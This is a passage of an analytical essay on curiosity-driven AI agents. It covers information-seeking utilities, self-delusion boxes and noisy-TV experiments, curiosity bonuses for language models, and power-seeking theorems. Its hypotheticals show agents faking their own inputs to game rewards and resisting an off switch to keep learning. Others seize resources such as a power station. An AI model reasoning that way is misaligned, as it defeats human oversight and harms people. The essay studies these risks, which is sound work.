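| Lead of heads over tails, or of tails over heads | Belief in the favoured hypothesis | Expected gain from the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| 1 | 70% | 0.10 bits |
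| 2 | 84% | 0.06 bits |
| 3 | 93% | 0.03 bits |
| 5 | 98.6% | 0.007 bits |

In 10,000 flips, the lead returns to zero about 80 times on average, and each time the agent again expects to gain 0.12 bits. The gains it expects before each flip add up to about 45 bits after 10,000 flips and about 450 after a million. Its actual gains mostly cancel out, and their sum can never exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with. If one of its two hypotheses were true, the expected gains would add up to no more than 2 bits on average, no matter how many flips it made.

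The agent can leave the coin for another source of information, because its beliefs about the coin change only when it flips it. An agent that looks one cycle ahead and can learn 0.01 bits per look from another source will leave the coin as soon as the lead reaches five, which takes 25 flips on average. It returns only when the other source offers less than 0.007 bits. The agent therefore spends little time on the coin while there is much to learn elsewhere, but once nothing is left to learn elsewhere, it can go on flipping forever, believing that it is learning something.

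The endless swings also depend on the two hypotheses being equally wrong. If the coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, the agent would start to settle on 70 per cent after a few thousand flips. It would then lose interest in the coin while being almost certain of something false. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a similar learner that allows biases of only 0.2 and 0.8. When the true bias is 0.6, this learner becomes convinced of 0.8, though it needs considerably more flips than it would if 0.8 were true. The paper also cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford, in which a learner with an infinite-dimensional model always puts most of its belief in some bad hypothesis but keeps changing which one, so a rich model class can produce endless swings without an exact tie.

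Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would solve the problem. If all three hypotheses started equally likely, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the fair coin would be about 6,000 times as probable as either of the others, and the expected gain would shrink toward zero. But the designers would have to think of this hypothesis in advance, and the agent's utility function gives it no reason to notice that one is missing.

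Statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose experiments by expected information gain. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that a wrong model does damage twice, because it determines both which results the experimenter expects and how those results change the experimenter's beliefs. An experiment may therefore look highly informative and fail to deliver. They treat the choice as a game against an opponent who may shift the true probabilities away from the model by a limited amount, and they choose the experiment with the best worst case. For a given degree of trust in the model, $\alpha$, the value of an experiment becomes

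$$I_\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\log_2\sum_e\Big[\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)^{\alpha}\Big]^{1/\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary expected gain. Lower values of $\alpha$ correspond to more distrust. In the examples here, setting $\alpha=1/2$ reduces the value of the first coin flip from 0.12 bits to 0.06 and that of the first look through the frosted pane from 0.53 to 0.32. Opening the door is still worth 1 bit, because each hypothesis about the room completely rules out one of the two views. So a robust knowledge seeker would be less attracted to the coin. But its beliefs would still swing forever, because each flip would change the odds by a fixed factor, now the square root of 7/3.

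A missing hypothesis can also make the delusion box attractive. Suppose the box can replace the agent's observations with flips of a fair coin, but the agent believes the coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. The agent will expect to learn something about the box from the fake observations. If it has nothing better to study, it may keep the box switched on indefinitely.

### A program that the agent cannot predict

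Hibbard's more cautious version of the argument requires a box that cannot generate random observations. Ring and Orseau's programs meet this condition because they are deterministic. However, deterministic code can still produce observations that an agent with limited computing power cannot distinguish from random ones.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from cryptography, the pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret number, the seed, into a much longer string of bits. An observer who lacks the seed and has only a feasible amount of computing time cannot distinguish the string from truly random bits, or predict its next bit, with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, and modern cryptography depends on them.

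This does not immediately mean that an agent can surprise itself. If it wrote the program and chose the seed, it can simulate the program and know the output in advance. To be surprised, it must lack either the seed or the time to run the simulation. It might tell the box to take the seed from a clock that the agent has not read, or it might delete its own copy of the seed. It might also write a program that needs a trillion steps for each symbol, when the agent can compute only a million steps per cycle and the box is much faster. A crude planner might not try to simulate the program at all.

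The following claims about the three knowledge seekers are inferred from their definitions, and nobody appears to have proved or tested them. If such a program displays one of 256 symbols in each cycle, both entropy seekers value it as highly as a truly random screen. An entropy seeker with limited computing power can therefore fake its utility even in a completely deterministic world, which the ideal version cannot do.

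As with the noisy screen, the information seeker has no reason to watch if it treats the symbols as noise. But if it treats each symbol as evidence about an unknown program or seed, it may overestimate how much it learns. An ideal agent would identify a 128-bit seed after about 16 symbols and predict the rest perfectly, so it could gain at most 128 bits. A bounded agent cannot work out the seed from the symbols, so each symbol is as unpredictable to it as the last. If its approximate formula credits it with 8 bits per symbol, it will count 8,000 bits after 1,000 symbols, more than 60 times the information in the seed.

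Refusing to count anything the agent could in principle have calculated would exclude much real learning. Finzi and colleagues point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without new outside data. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot add information, yet a computationally bounded observer can learn from its result. They propose a measure, epiplexity, that counts the structure such an observer can extract from data and leaves out whatever looks random to it. Pseudorandom symbols have almost no epiplexity.

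Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, not as an agent's goal. As a goal, it would remove the attraction of the pseudorandom screen but create a different one. They observe that the simple rules of the Game of Life produce moving objects whose behaviour a bounded observer can learn to predict. An agent that valued such structure could have its delusion box display a simulated world and learn about that world instead of the real one.

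Limited computing power can also give the agent a good reason to use the box. If the view through the door is encrypted in a code that a faster box can break but the agent cannot, the agent learns nothing from the view until the box decrypts it and shows whether there is a garden or a wall. Yet by the data-processing inequality, the decrypted view contains no more information about the room than the encrypted one. A bounded knowledge seeker may therefore learn more about the real world by altering its observations, and the inequality no longer separates programs that help it see from those that only distract it.

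## Do curiosity rewards in neural networks keep the resistance?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of possible environments with a weight for each. Engineers therefore can't simply read the beliefs that an information seeker's utility requires. Instead, they use curiosity rewards, which the system computes from its own predictions and an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm tries to increase. Rewards for prediction errors resemble the entropy seeker's utility, while rewards for changes in belief or for disagreement among several networks resemble the information seeker's.

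### Paying for prediction errors

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained one network to turn each camera image $s$ into a short list of features, $\phi(s)$, and another to predict the next features from the current ones and the agent's action. The reward is the squared error of the prediction $\hat\phi$, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

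$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Apart from constants, this is the surprise, $-\log p$, of a model that assumes noise of a fixed size. It is Shannon-KSA's utility with a single network in place of the mixture. An information seeker compares several hypotheses, but here there is only one network, so the reward cannot distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25 forever.

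Pathak and colleagues knew of this danger and gave the example of leaves moving in a breeze. To avoid it, they trained the features to predict the agent's action from two successive images. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the features to represent them. But this works only for noise that the agent does not cause. If pressing a button brings up a random picture, the new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training can push the features to include it.

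Researchers knew about the underlying problem long before. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, soon encountered the noisy television problem, and suggested rewarding only errors that shrink over time.

### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents rewarded for prediction error in 54 simulated environments. Noise did not visibly distract the agents in the games, so the researchers set up a test in a nine-room maze to see whether it could. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and receives a task reward only when it reaches the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, while those that also received a curiosity reward typically learned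 to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with features from an untrained random network, though in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent that is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

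The remote control resembles a delusion box because the agent's own action produces a worthless input that raises its score. But the television fills only part of the view, the rest of the observation is accurate, and the agent cannot choose the picture. The television is like a delusion box with a single program that writes random images into one corner of the scene, whereas the programs in Ring and Orseau's box are deterministic. A permanent fake image, which satisfies a goal-seeking agent, would soon stop rewarding a prediction-error agent because the agent would learn to predict it.

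Slow or incomplete training might explain why agents are drawn to the television. Viteri and colleagues avoid this complication by calculating the best possible behaviour under each reward in a small example. A machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display, or keep the display on and lose the chance to inspect. The display shows partly random symbols, whose probabilities the agent already knows.

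With Shannon-KSA's or Square-KSA's reward, the best policy is to keep the display on, whatever the discount factor. The same is true of a reward for rarely seen symbols if the agent counts at least 64 steps. These agents would be distracted even if their training were perfect. With discounted information gain, inspection is always the best policy. Without discounting, waiting for the alarm is equally good, because the agent expects to learn the same 2 bits eventually.

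### Information gain about a network's parameters

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, gave the network explicit beliefs about its own parameters, $\theta$. Each parameter has a bell curve with a mean and a width, and $q_t(\theta)$ stands for all the curves together. The agent receives the task reward $r$ plus the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones:

$$r'_t = r_t+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{t+1}(\theta)\,\|\,q_t(\theta)\big)$$

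This is KL-KSA's information gain, with network settings in place of environments. Even if the network updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, the agent's total information gain would have no fixed limit, unlike that of an information seeker with finite prior entropy. A parameter is continuous, so no finite amount of data determines it exactly. Suppose a screen's brightness varies randomly around an unknown average, and the agent's initial uncertainty about the average equals the noise in a single look. After $n$ looks, the agent has gained $\tfrac12\log_2(1+n)$ bits, or about 5 bits after 1,000 looks and 10 after a million. The total grows without limit, but the thousandth look adds only 0.0007 bits, so the agent still gets almost no reward for continuing to watch.

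VIME's updates are approximate, which weakens the argument further. Each parameter has its own bell curve, so the beliefs cannot capture how parameters depend on one another. To calculate the reward, VIME takes a single optimisation step towards the new beliefs. Different parameter settings can make identical predictions, so an imperfect update may move the network from one to another and produce a reward even though the agent has learned nothing about the world. Training uses a pool of recent experience, so the network may forget what it learned earlier and be rewarded for learning it again.

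VIME also divides each bonus by the median over recent trajectories. If a noisy screen still yields a divergence of 0.001 and the recent median is also 0.001, the agent receives a bonus of about 1, which may exceed the reward from its task. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division has the same effect as using the raw bonus, since differences between bonuses vanish once the network has fully learned its environment. But division preserves ratios. If the screen still yields ten times as much divergence as anything else, its bonus remains ten times as large, however small both divergences become. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that a persistent bonus may bias trained policies away from the best solution.

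*VIME* shows that its curiosity reward clearly helps in simulated control tasks with rare rewards, where agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. This is evidence that the reward produces good exploration, but not that it makes an agent resist self-delusion when it can corrupt its own input.

It also matters what the beliefs are about. Some systems reward information about the current state of the world rather than about how the world works. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. The agent learns which face came up only after each throw, so each throw gives it a reward of $\ln 6$ nats, or about 2.6 bits. An agent that already knows the die is fair can keep earning this reward forever.

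### Disagreement among several networks

A cheaper substitute for beliefs is to train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, each with different starting parameters and its own random sample of the data. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built the idea into an agent called Plan2Explore, which learns a model of the world and looks for future disagreement by planning inside that model. If network $k$ of $K$ predicts $\mu_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the reward is:

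$$D=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

Sekar and colleagues derive this from expected information gain. They treat the five networks as the only hypotheses and, as in KL-KSA, subtract the expected noise from the total uncertainty. They model the noise in each network as the same size everywhere, so the noise term is a constant and drops out. Total uncertainty grows as the networks' predictions move apart. Since it has no convenient formula, Sekar and colleagues replace it with the variance, $D$.

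In the random-pixel example, all five networks learn that the average is 0.5. If each network only averages its own $n$ observations, their disagreement is about $0.25/n$. It falls to 0.0025 after 100 observations, while the prediction error stays at 0.25. The agent therefore still has reason to leave the screen. A delusion box that always shows a red lamp would also lose its appeal, because all five networks would soon predict red.

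This protection is weaker than the ideal agent's. Finding out which of five hypotheses is true yields at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, but the variance of five networks' predictions has no such limit. If the predictions are already far apart, doubling the distance between them quadruples the reward and adds almost no information. An unfamiliar input with extreme values can therefore earn more reward than a more informative one. Five similar networks may also share a mistake, and because their predictions agree, the agent has no reason to correct it.

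Whether the disagreement reward fades also depends on the networks learning to predict the average outcome. The 2019 paper by Pathak and colleagues describes a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict, though not truly random. An agent rewarded for prediction error could play with the keys forever, while one rewarded for disagreement among its networks will stop playing with them only if the networks settle on similar predictions.

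The same paper tested disagreement in the maze with the television and remote control. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the television, and disagreement did better with it. In a simpler test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement reward fell almost to zero in both cases. The prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random digits.

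### When the agent can replace its own view

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses environments that more closely resemble the delusion box. In one of its mazes, when the agent chooses to stand still, a random photograph replaces its entire view. In another task, the agent drives a car in a valley and has an extra control. When it sets this control above zero, the car freezes and the agent receives random numbers instead of its true position and speed.

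Hou and colleagues compared several existing rewards with their own, Learning Progress Monitoring, which the agent receives when its model improves. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the actual error after the update. Noise should produce no reward, because training does not reduce the error in predicting it.

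For the car, the researchers divided all combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. The table gives averages over five runs. Random network distillation rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, untrained network. The method in the last row subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error.

| Reward | Cells visited without fake inputs | With fake inputs available | Relative loss |
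|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among networks | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |

Prediction error and disagreement perform almost equally without fake inputs but differ sharply with them, as the theory predicts. The subtraction in the last row makes the ideal information seeker immune to noise, but here it depends on a network's estimate of the noise and fails to protect the agent. With fake inputs available, learning progress led disagreement by 6 points, but this could be chance, because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points over five runs.

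Attraction to the fake inputs is only one possible cause of the losses in exploration. The car cannot move while the agent receives these inputs, so an agent that was indifferent to them but sometimes chose them by accident would also explore less. A count of how often each agent chose them would be more direct evidence. In the maze, where the agent also stands still to see the photographs, the agent rewarded for learning progress reached an average of 1,340 of 2,176 possible positions over ten runs, the best result of any method.

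Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about noise, their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They also prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Their theorem does not give an upper bound of this kind, which would help the agent resist fakes by preventing a large reward for very little information.

An agent can also make real learning progress on something worthless. Lewandowski and colleagues study a reward for reducing prediction error through continued learning. They include an idealised agent that writes all of its own input and then reads it back. This agent seeks patterns that it can learn but has not yet learned, and it creates new ones by changing its own behaviour. That is intended, because the experiment tests whether networks can keep learning. But an agent with a delusion box could earn the same reward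 by studying its own inventions. In the experiment, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to keep learning, while deep linear networks did better as their size increased. The limit came from the networks' ability to learn, not from any preference for true observations.

### Bonuses for language models

Language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded only for a correct final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that they explore mainly by picking words at random from their own predicted probabilities, and that curiosity rewards are added to this. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many recent versions of these rewards, including bonuses for uncertainty, random network distillation and measures of how much an answer differs in meaning from others. *ExTra* (2026), for example, measures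 the distance between numerical summaries of sentences.

These bonuses are easier to manipulate than the reward in the maze because the model writes the text that determines its bonus. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for answers with high perplexity, meaning those to which the model itself assigned low probability. This is again an entropy seeker's reward, and the model can raise it by writing strange text. According to the paper, an unrestricted bonus might encourage surprising but poor or inaccurate answers, and the method caps the bonus at $1/\kappa$ of the size of the task reward.

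Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\kappa$ is 3. The bonus for a correct answer is then at most 1/3, and a wrong answer gets no bonus. If wrong answers get −1 instead, their total reward with the bonus is at most −2/3. The cap therefore prevents a strange wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one. But the bonus still doesn't measure learning, and the model still gets more reward for an odd correct answer than for an ordinary one.

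Other methods need similar restrictions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable words cannot dominate its curiosity reward. *Count Counts* (2025) limits the total bonus and excludes irrelevant content, such as computer code when the model has to solve a mathematics problem without tools. The designers therefore have to recognise worthless output in advance, much as they would have to know which part of an agent's action controls a delusion box. No one appears to have published a language-model equivalent of the remote-control test, which would compare information gain with perplexity when the model can produce its own distractions, so the evidence so far consists mostly of the precautions that designers considered necessary.

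### What enough curiosity can guarantee

Most of these systems add curiosity to a task. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove when such a combination leads an agent to the truth. Their agent chooses the query $x$ that maximises

$$\beta_t\,I(s;(x,y))-\mathbb{E}[h_t(y)]$$

Here $s$ is the unknown fact, $y$ is the outcome, $I$ is the expected information gain, and $h_t$ is the agent's estimate of how bad an outcome is. The curiosity coefficient $\beta_t$ is the value of one bit. The theorem requires finite initial uncertainty, $H_0$, and a $\beta_t$ large enough that, for at least one query, the value of the information is at least the expected $h_t$. If a query has an expected $h_t$ of 0.5 and yields 1 bit, $\beta_t$ must be at least 0.5. If it yields only 0.01 bits, $\beta_t$ must be at least 50.

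The last requirement is that wrong hypotheses predict worse outcomes than the true one, by an average margin of at least $A$. Li and colleagues then state that the expected belief in wrong hypotheses falls to $\varepsilon$ or less after

$$T\ge\frac{\bar\beta\,H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\bar\beta$ is the largest curiosity coefficient used. With 3 bits of uncertainty, $\bar\beta=2$, $A=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives 120 steps.

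The published proof shows slightly less, because it bounds the average error over all $T$ steps. This guarantees a small error on at least one step, but not necessarily the last. The proof also averages over the outcomes the agent expects rather than those the true world produces. Both gaps can be closed. When data come from the true world, a Bayesian agent's expected belief in the truth never falls, so the last step is the best one. However, the bound must then be divided by the prior weight of the truth. With eight equally likely worlds, this raises the number of steps needed from 120 to 960.

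A delusion box violates the requirement about wrong hypotheses. If the agent shows itself a fixed, harmless outcome, every hypothesis predicts the same thing, so $A$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem also gives the agent no reason to avoid such a query. A fake outcome with no cost and no information scores 0, which is higher than the score of any real query whose information is worth less than its cost.

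A second theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on cumulative regret, the total shortfall from the best outcomes. It assumes that each outcome is a genuine, if noisy, measurement of the function the agent wants to optimise. If one available query faked a perfect outcome, choosing it would count as success under the theorem. The bound does include the largest possible error in the agent's cost estimate at each step, so an estimate that is always off by 1 adds 1,000 to the bound after 1,000 steps. In an experiment on allocating energy in a power grid, a constant bias in the estimate made regret grow roughly in proportion to time, even though the agent was still curious.

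## Would a knowledge seeker gather resources and power?

An agent that refuses to fake its inputs might still seek control of much of the world. For AIXI, faking inputs and seeking control go together, because control of the world would let it secure its reward. In an example from *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer, so AIXI would take over the world to control the key if it could. Wyeth and Hutter say this drive would arguably exist whatever form of reward people chose, and they treat it as a reason to study agents with other goals, including Orseau's knowledge seekers.

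A knowledge seeker has no reason to seize such a key, because pressing it would teach the agent nothing. But power would still help it learn, since better instruments, more energy, faster computers and a longer life all allow more experiments.

### Robots, doors and the off switch

Suppose there are 1,000 closed rooms, each equally likely to contain a garden or a brick wall. An information seeker can open one door per cycle, and it discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per cycle. Opening the doors one at a time is worth 10 bits. It could instead spend five cycles building nine robots and then open ten doors per cycle, with observations detailed enough to show all ten rooms. That plan is worth $0.9^5\cdot 10\cdot 10$, or about 59 bits, so the agent builds the robots first.

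The agent would build the robots even if doing so might destroy it, as long as the chance of destruction was below 83 per cent. This is because a 17 per cent chance of 59 bits is worth about as much to it as 10 bits for certain.

With only three rooms, the agent would do better to open the doors itself (2.71 bits) than to build the robots first (1.77 bits). The robots become worthwhile once there are 13 rooms. How much equipment the agent wants therefore depends on how much it still has to learn and how impatient it is.

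An agent that didn't discount the future and was certain to live forever would gain nothing from the robots, since it would see all 1,000 rooms eventually. But if there is a 1 per cent chance in every cycle that someone switches it off for good, it expects to see only 99 of them. Disabling the switch would gain it the other 901 bits, so it would have a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

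### What counts as power?

The general form of this argument comes from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that survival, resources and information help with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the idea using decision theory. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice, which gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power at a position in the tree that offers it a larger set of lotteries.

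To predict what an agent will do without knowing its goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw must favour no outcome over another and rule out no utility function, except that it almost certainly won't pick one that values all outcomes equally. How much one can then prove depends on which of several meanings "larger" has.

| Position A offers more power than position B if its lotteries include | A random agent that has to choose between them |
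|---|---|
| All of B's and some others | Is more likely to choose A |
| All of B's, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| All of B's after a relabelling of the outcomes, and some others | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| All of B's after a relabelling of the outcomes, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely to choose A |

The first result holds because the agent can do at A anything it could do at B. No agent loses by choosing A, and some utility functions will rank one of A's extra lotteries above everything B offers. For the second result, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one would improve the best lottery at B. If A offers every small variation on B's lotteries, it offers this improved lottery too, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose A.

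Tarsney thinks these results support the more familiar claims about survival, information and resources. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, over what happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power improve the agent's chances at many different goals, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every goal is an idealisation.

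The philosopher Gallow objects that defining power as an ability with no downside makes it useful by definition. Tarsney replies that the results also show what agents would give up for power. If A has room to spare in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for a chance of reaching A.

### What the theorems leave out

In real choices, one set of options rarely contains the other, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then show which position an agent is more likely to choose without some information about its goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position,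 where it is certain to get an outcome it likes, compared with a chance of 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4, compared with 1/9 in the first.

The theorems predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In a world of many competing agents, they may predict little, because seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life. They also do not account for any aversion an agent might have to seeking power, and they do not show that gaining power means taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with anything the others suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without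 anyone having lost power.

A knowledge seeker's goal is known, so it does not need to be drawn at random. Tarsney does not discuss this case, but the framework can be applied by treating the agent's final beliefs as the outcome, since its total information gain depends only on its initial and final beliefs. A laboratory that can run every experiment a smaller one can is then at least as valuable to the agent, and more valuable if it also allows a more informative experiment.

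The second result in the table, however, never applies to beliefs. If the agent thinks a garden and a wall are equally likely, no plan gives it more than a one-half chance of becoming certain that there is a garden, because a Bayesian agent's future beliefs must average out to its present ones. The agent therefore can't have absolute power over its own beliefs, meaning it can't fake knowledge, but this doesn't limit its power over telescopes, mines or people.

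A knowledge seeker also lacks most of the reasons other agents might have for restraint. It doesn't want a quiet life, and it has no aversion to power unless its designers add one. Its only reason not to seize a power station is the learning it would give up by doing so. Conflict with people would begin over the resources needed for research, such as electricity, because two agents can't use the same electricity, though they can share a discovery without either losing it.

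### How much is there to learn?

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that an information seeker can run out of things to learn. If its prior has finite entropy, its initial uncertainty limits how much information it can gain in total. An agent that considers 1,000 environments equally likely can gain at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and once it has learned all 10 it has no reason to guard its instruments. A reward maximiser that can receive 1 point per cycle can gain a million points over the next million cycles, so it has reason to guard its source of reward throughout.

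But even when the agent can learn only a limited amount, it will use any amount of resources to learn it. Suppose it has gained 9 bits easily, and the last one depends on a particle that only an accelerator as long as the equator could detect. A person might decide that the answer isn't worth the effort. The agent compares 1 bit with the value of its other options, which is now zero, so it builds the accelerator, as it would even for a hundredth of a bit.

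*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar case in which the agent explores without being curious. A superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a whole galaxy trying different recipes, until it expected to gain almost nothing from trying another. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. Unlike this agent, a knowledge seeker has no further goal that its exploration serves, but it too would eventually stop exploring if its uncertainty was finite and its experiments could resolve it.

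With the universal prior, even the limit on total information disappears. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that the entropy of any universal probability over finite strings is infinite. A simpler prior shows how this can happen. Divide the hypotheses into groups, and give group $k$ a total weight of $2^{-k}$, shared equally among $2^{2^k}$ hypotheses. The first group has 4 hypotheses that share a weight of 1/2, the second has 16 that share 1/4, and the third has 256 that share 1/8. Finding the right hypothesis within group $k$ takes $2^k$ bits, so each group adds at least this much to the entropy:

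$$2^{-k}\cdot 2^{k} = 1\ \text{bit}$$

There are infinitely many groups, so the total is infinite. A computer can list these weights, and for any such list, a universal prior gives every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of its listed weight. The universal prior's entropy must therefore be infinite too. The same reasoning applies to environments, for example if each hypothesis stands for a world that displays a different string. Nothing guarantees that an agent with this prior is close to finished, however much it has learned.

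The limit of $\log_2 N$ bits per cycle for $N$ possible percepts still holds. With a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, as in Leike and Hutter's definition of knowledge seekers, the total is therefore at most $m\log_2 N$. With a discount of $\gamma$ per cycle and no end to its life, the agent's value satisfies

$$V\;\le\;\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\log_2 N\;=\;\frac{\log_2 N}{1-\gamma}$$

With 256 possible percepts and a discount of 0.9, no plan can be worth more than 80 bits, even if the prior has infinite entropy. With a discount of 0.999, the limit is 8,000 bits.

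In the formal theory, the set of $N$ possible percepts is fixed, so a second telescope helps only if it makes the agent's observations more informative. An agent that already learns nearly $\log_2 N$ bits per cycle, the maximum, has little use for more equipment. A real machine could add another camera and receive twice as many bits per cycle, so this limit would hold only if the designers could stop it from extending its own senses.

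Heavy discounting also makes long campaigns unattractive. With a discount factor of 0.9 per cycle, a discovery 100 cycles away has to be about 37,600 times as large as one available now to be worth as much. With a factor of 0.999, the same delay reduces its value by only about 10 per cent. An impatient knowledge seeker would not spend a century gaining control of a country's laboratories, but it would still seize a laboratory if it could do so quickly.

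### Does curiosity itself include a wish for control?

So far, power has been a means to knowledge. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the connection is closer and that an agent may seek power directly, as a consequence of its drive to reduce uncertainty. They rely on a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices can influence what happens next. If $z$ is a sequence of actions and $h'$ the history that results, empowerment is the mutual information between them, for the best possible way of choosing the actions:

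$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(z)} I(z;h')$$

An agent has high empowerment when it can bring about many outcomes that differ recognisably from one another. Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They add a term that measures how far its behaviour $\zeta$ still is from the optimal behaviour $\pi^*$, and show that this term also appears in a formula for empowerment:

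$$\text{variational empowerment} = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta) + I(z;h')$$

As Self-AIXI learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. The paper concludes that an ideal agent maximises empowerment, so it can seek power for its own sake and not only to secure later rewards. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same immediate reward, but one allows many actions and the other allows few. A pure reward maximiser might be indifferent, but an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

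The formula doesn't support so strong a conclusion. When the divergence reaches zero, variational empowerment equals true empowerment, but true empowerment may still be small. An agent locked in a cell where it can only wait is behaving optimally, so its divergence is zero, but it has no influence over what happens next. The first term reflects that the agent has learned to act well, but gives it no reason to move to a place where it can do more.

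The paper's agent also differs from a knowledge seeker. It maximises reward plus the extra term, and the information in that term concerns the link between its actions and their results, whereas an information seeker values the link between its observations and the unknown environment. Small examples, which are not from the paper, show how much the two can differ over a single cycle.

| Situation | Empowerment | Best expected information gain |
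|---|---|---|
| Eight switches control eight lamps, and the agent knows the wiring | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| A letter arrives whatever the agent does, and is equally likely to say yes or no | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One switch controls one lamp, but it may be wired backwards | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same switch after the agent has tried it | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that wanted empowerment would stay at the eight switches forever, while an information seeker would leave them to read the letter. In the two-region example, the region that allows more actions also offers more information, so we can't tell whether the actions or the information attract the agent.

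The last two rows support part of the argument. Before the agent tries the switch, the two positions are equally likely to light the lamp, so the agent has no control over the result. Trying the switch once teaches it 1 bit and gives it control of the lamp. In cases like this, an agent that only wants to know how things work gains power over them as a by-product, even if it uses that power only for further experiments.

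Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and describe their results as mainly conceptual. They warn that the danger of power-seeking extends to apparently harmless goals, such as an AI scientist's pursuit of truth purely out of curiosity. Their mathematics does not establish this for an information seeker. Its interest in power remains a means to an end, though the harm to people whose power station it took would be much the same.

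### Are people interesting enough to keep?

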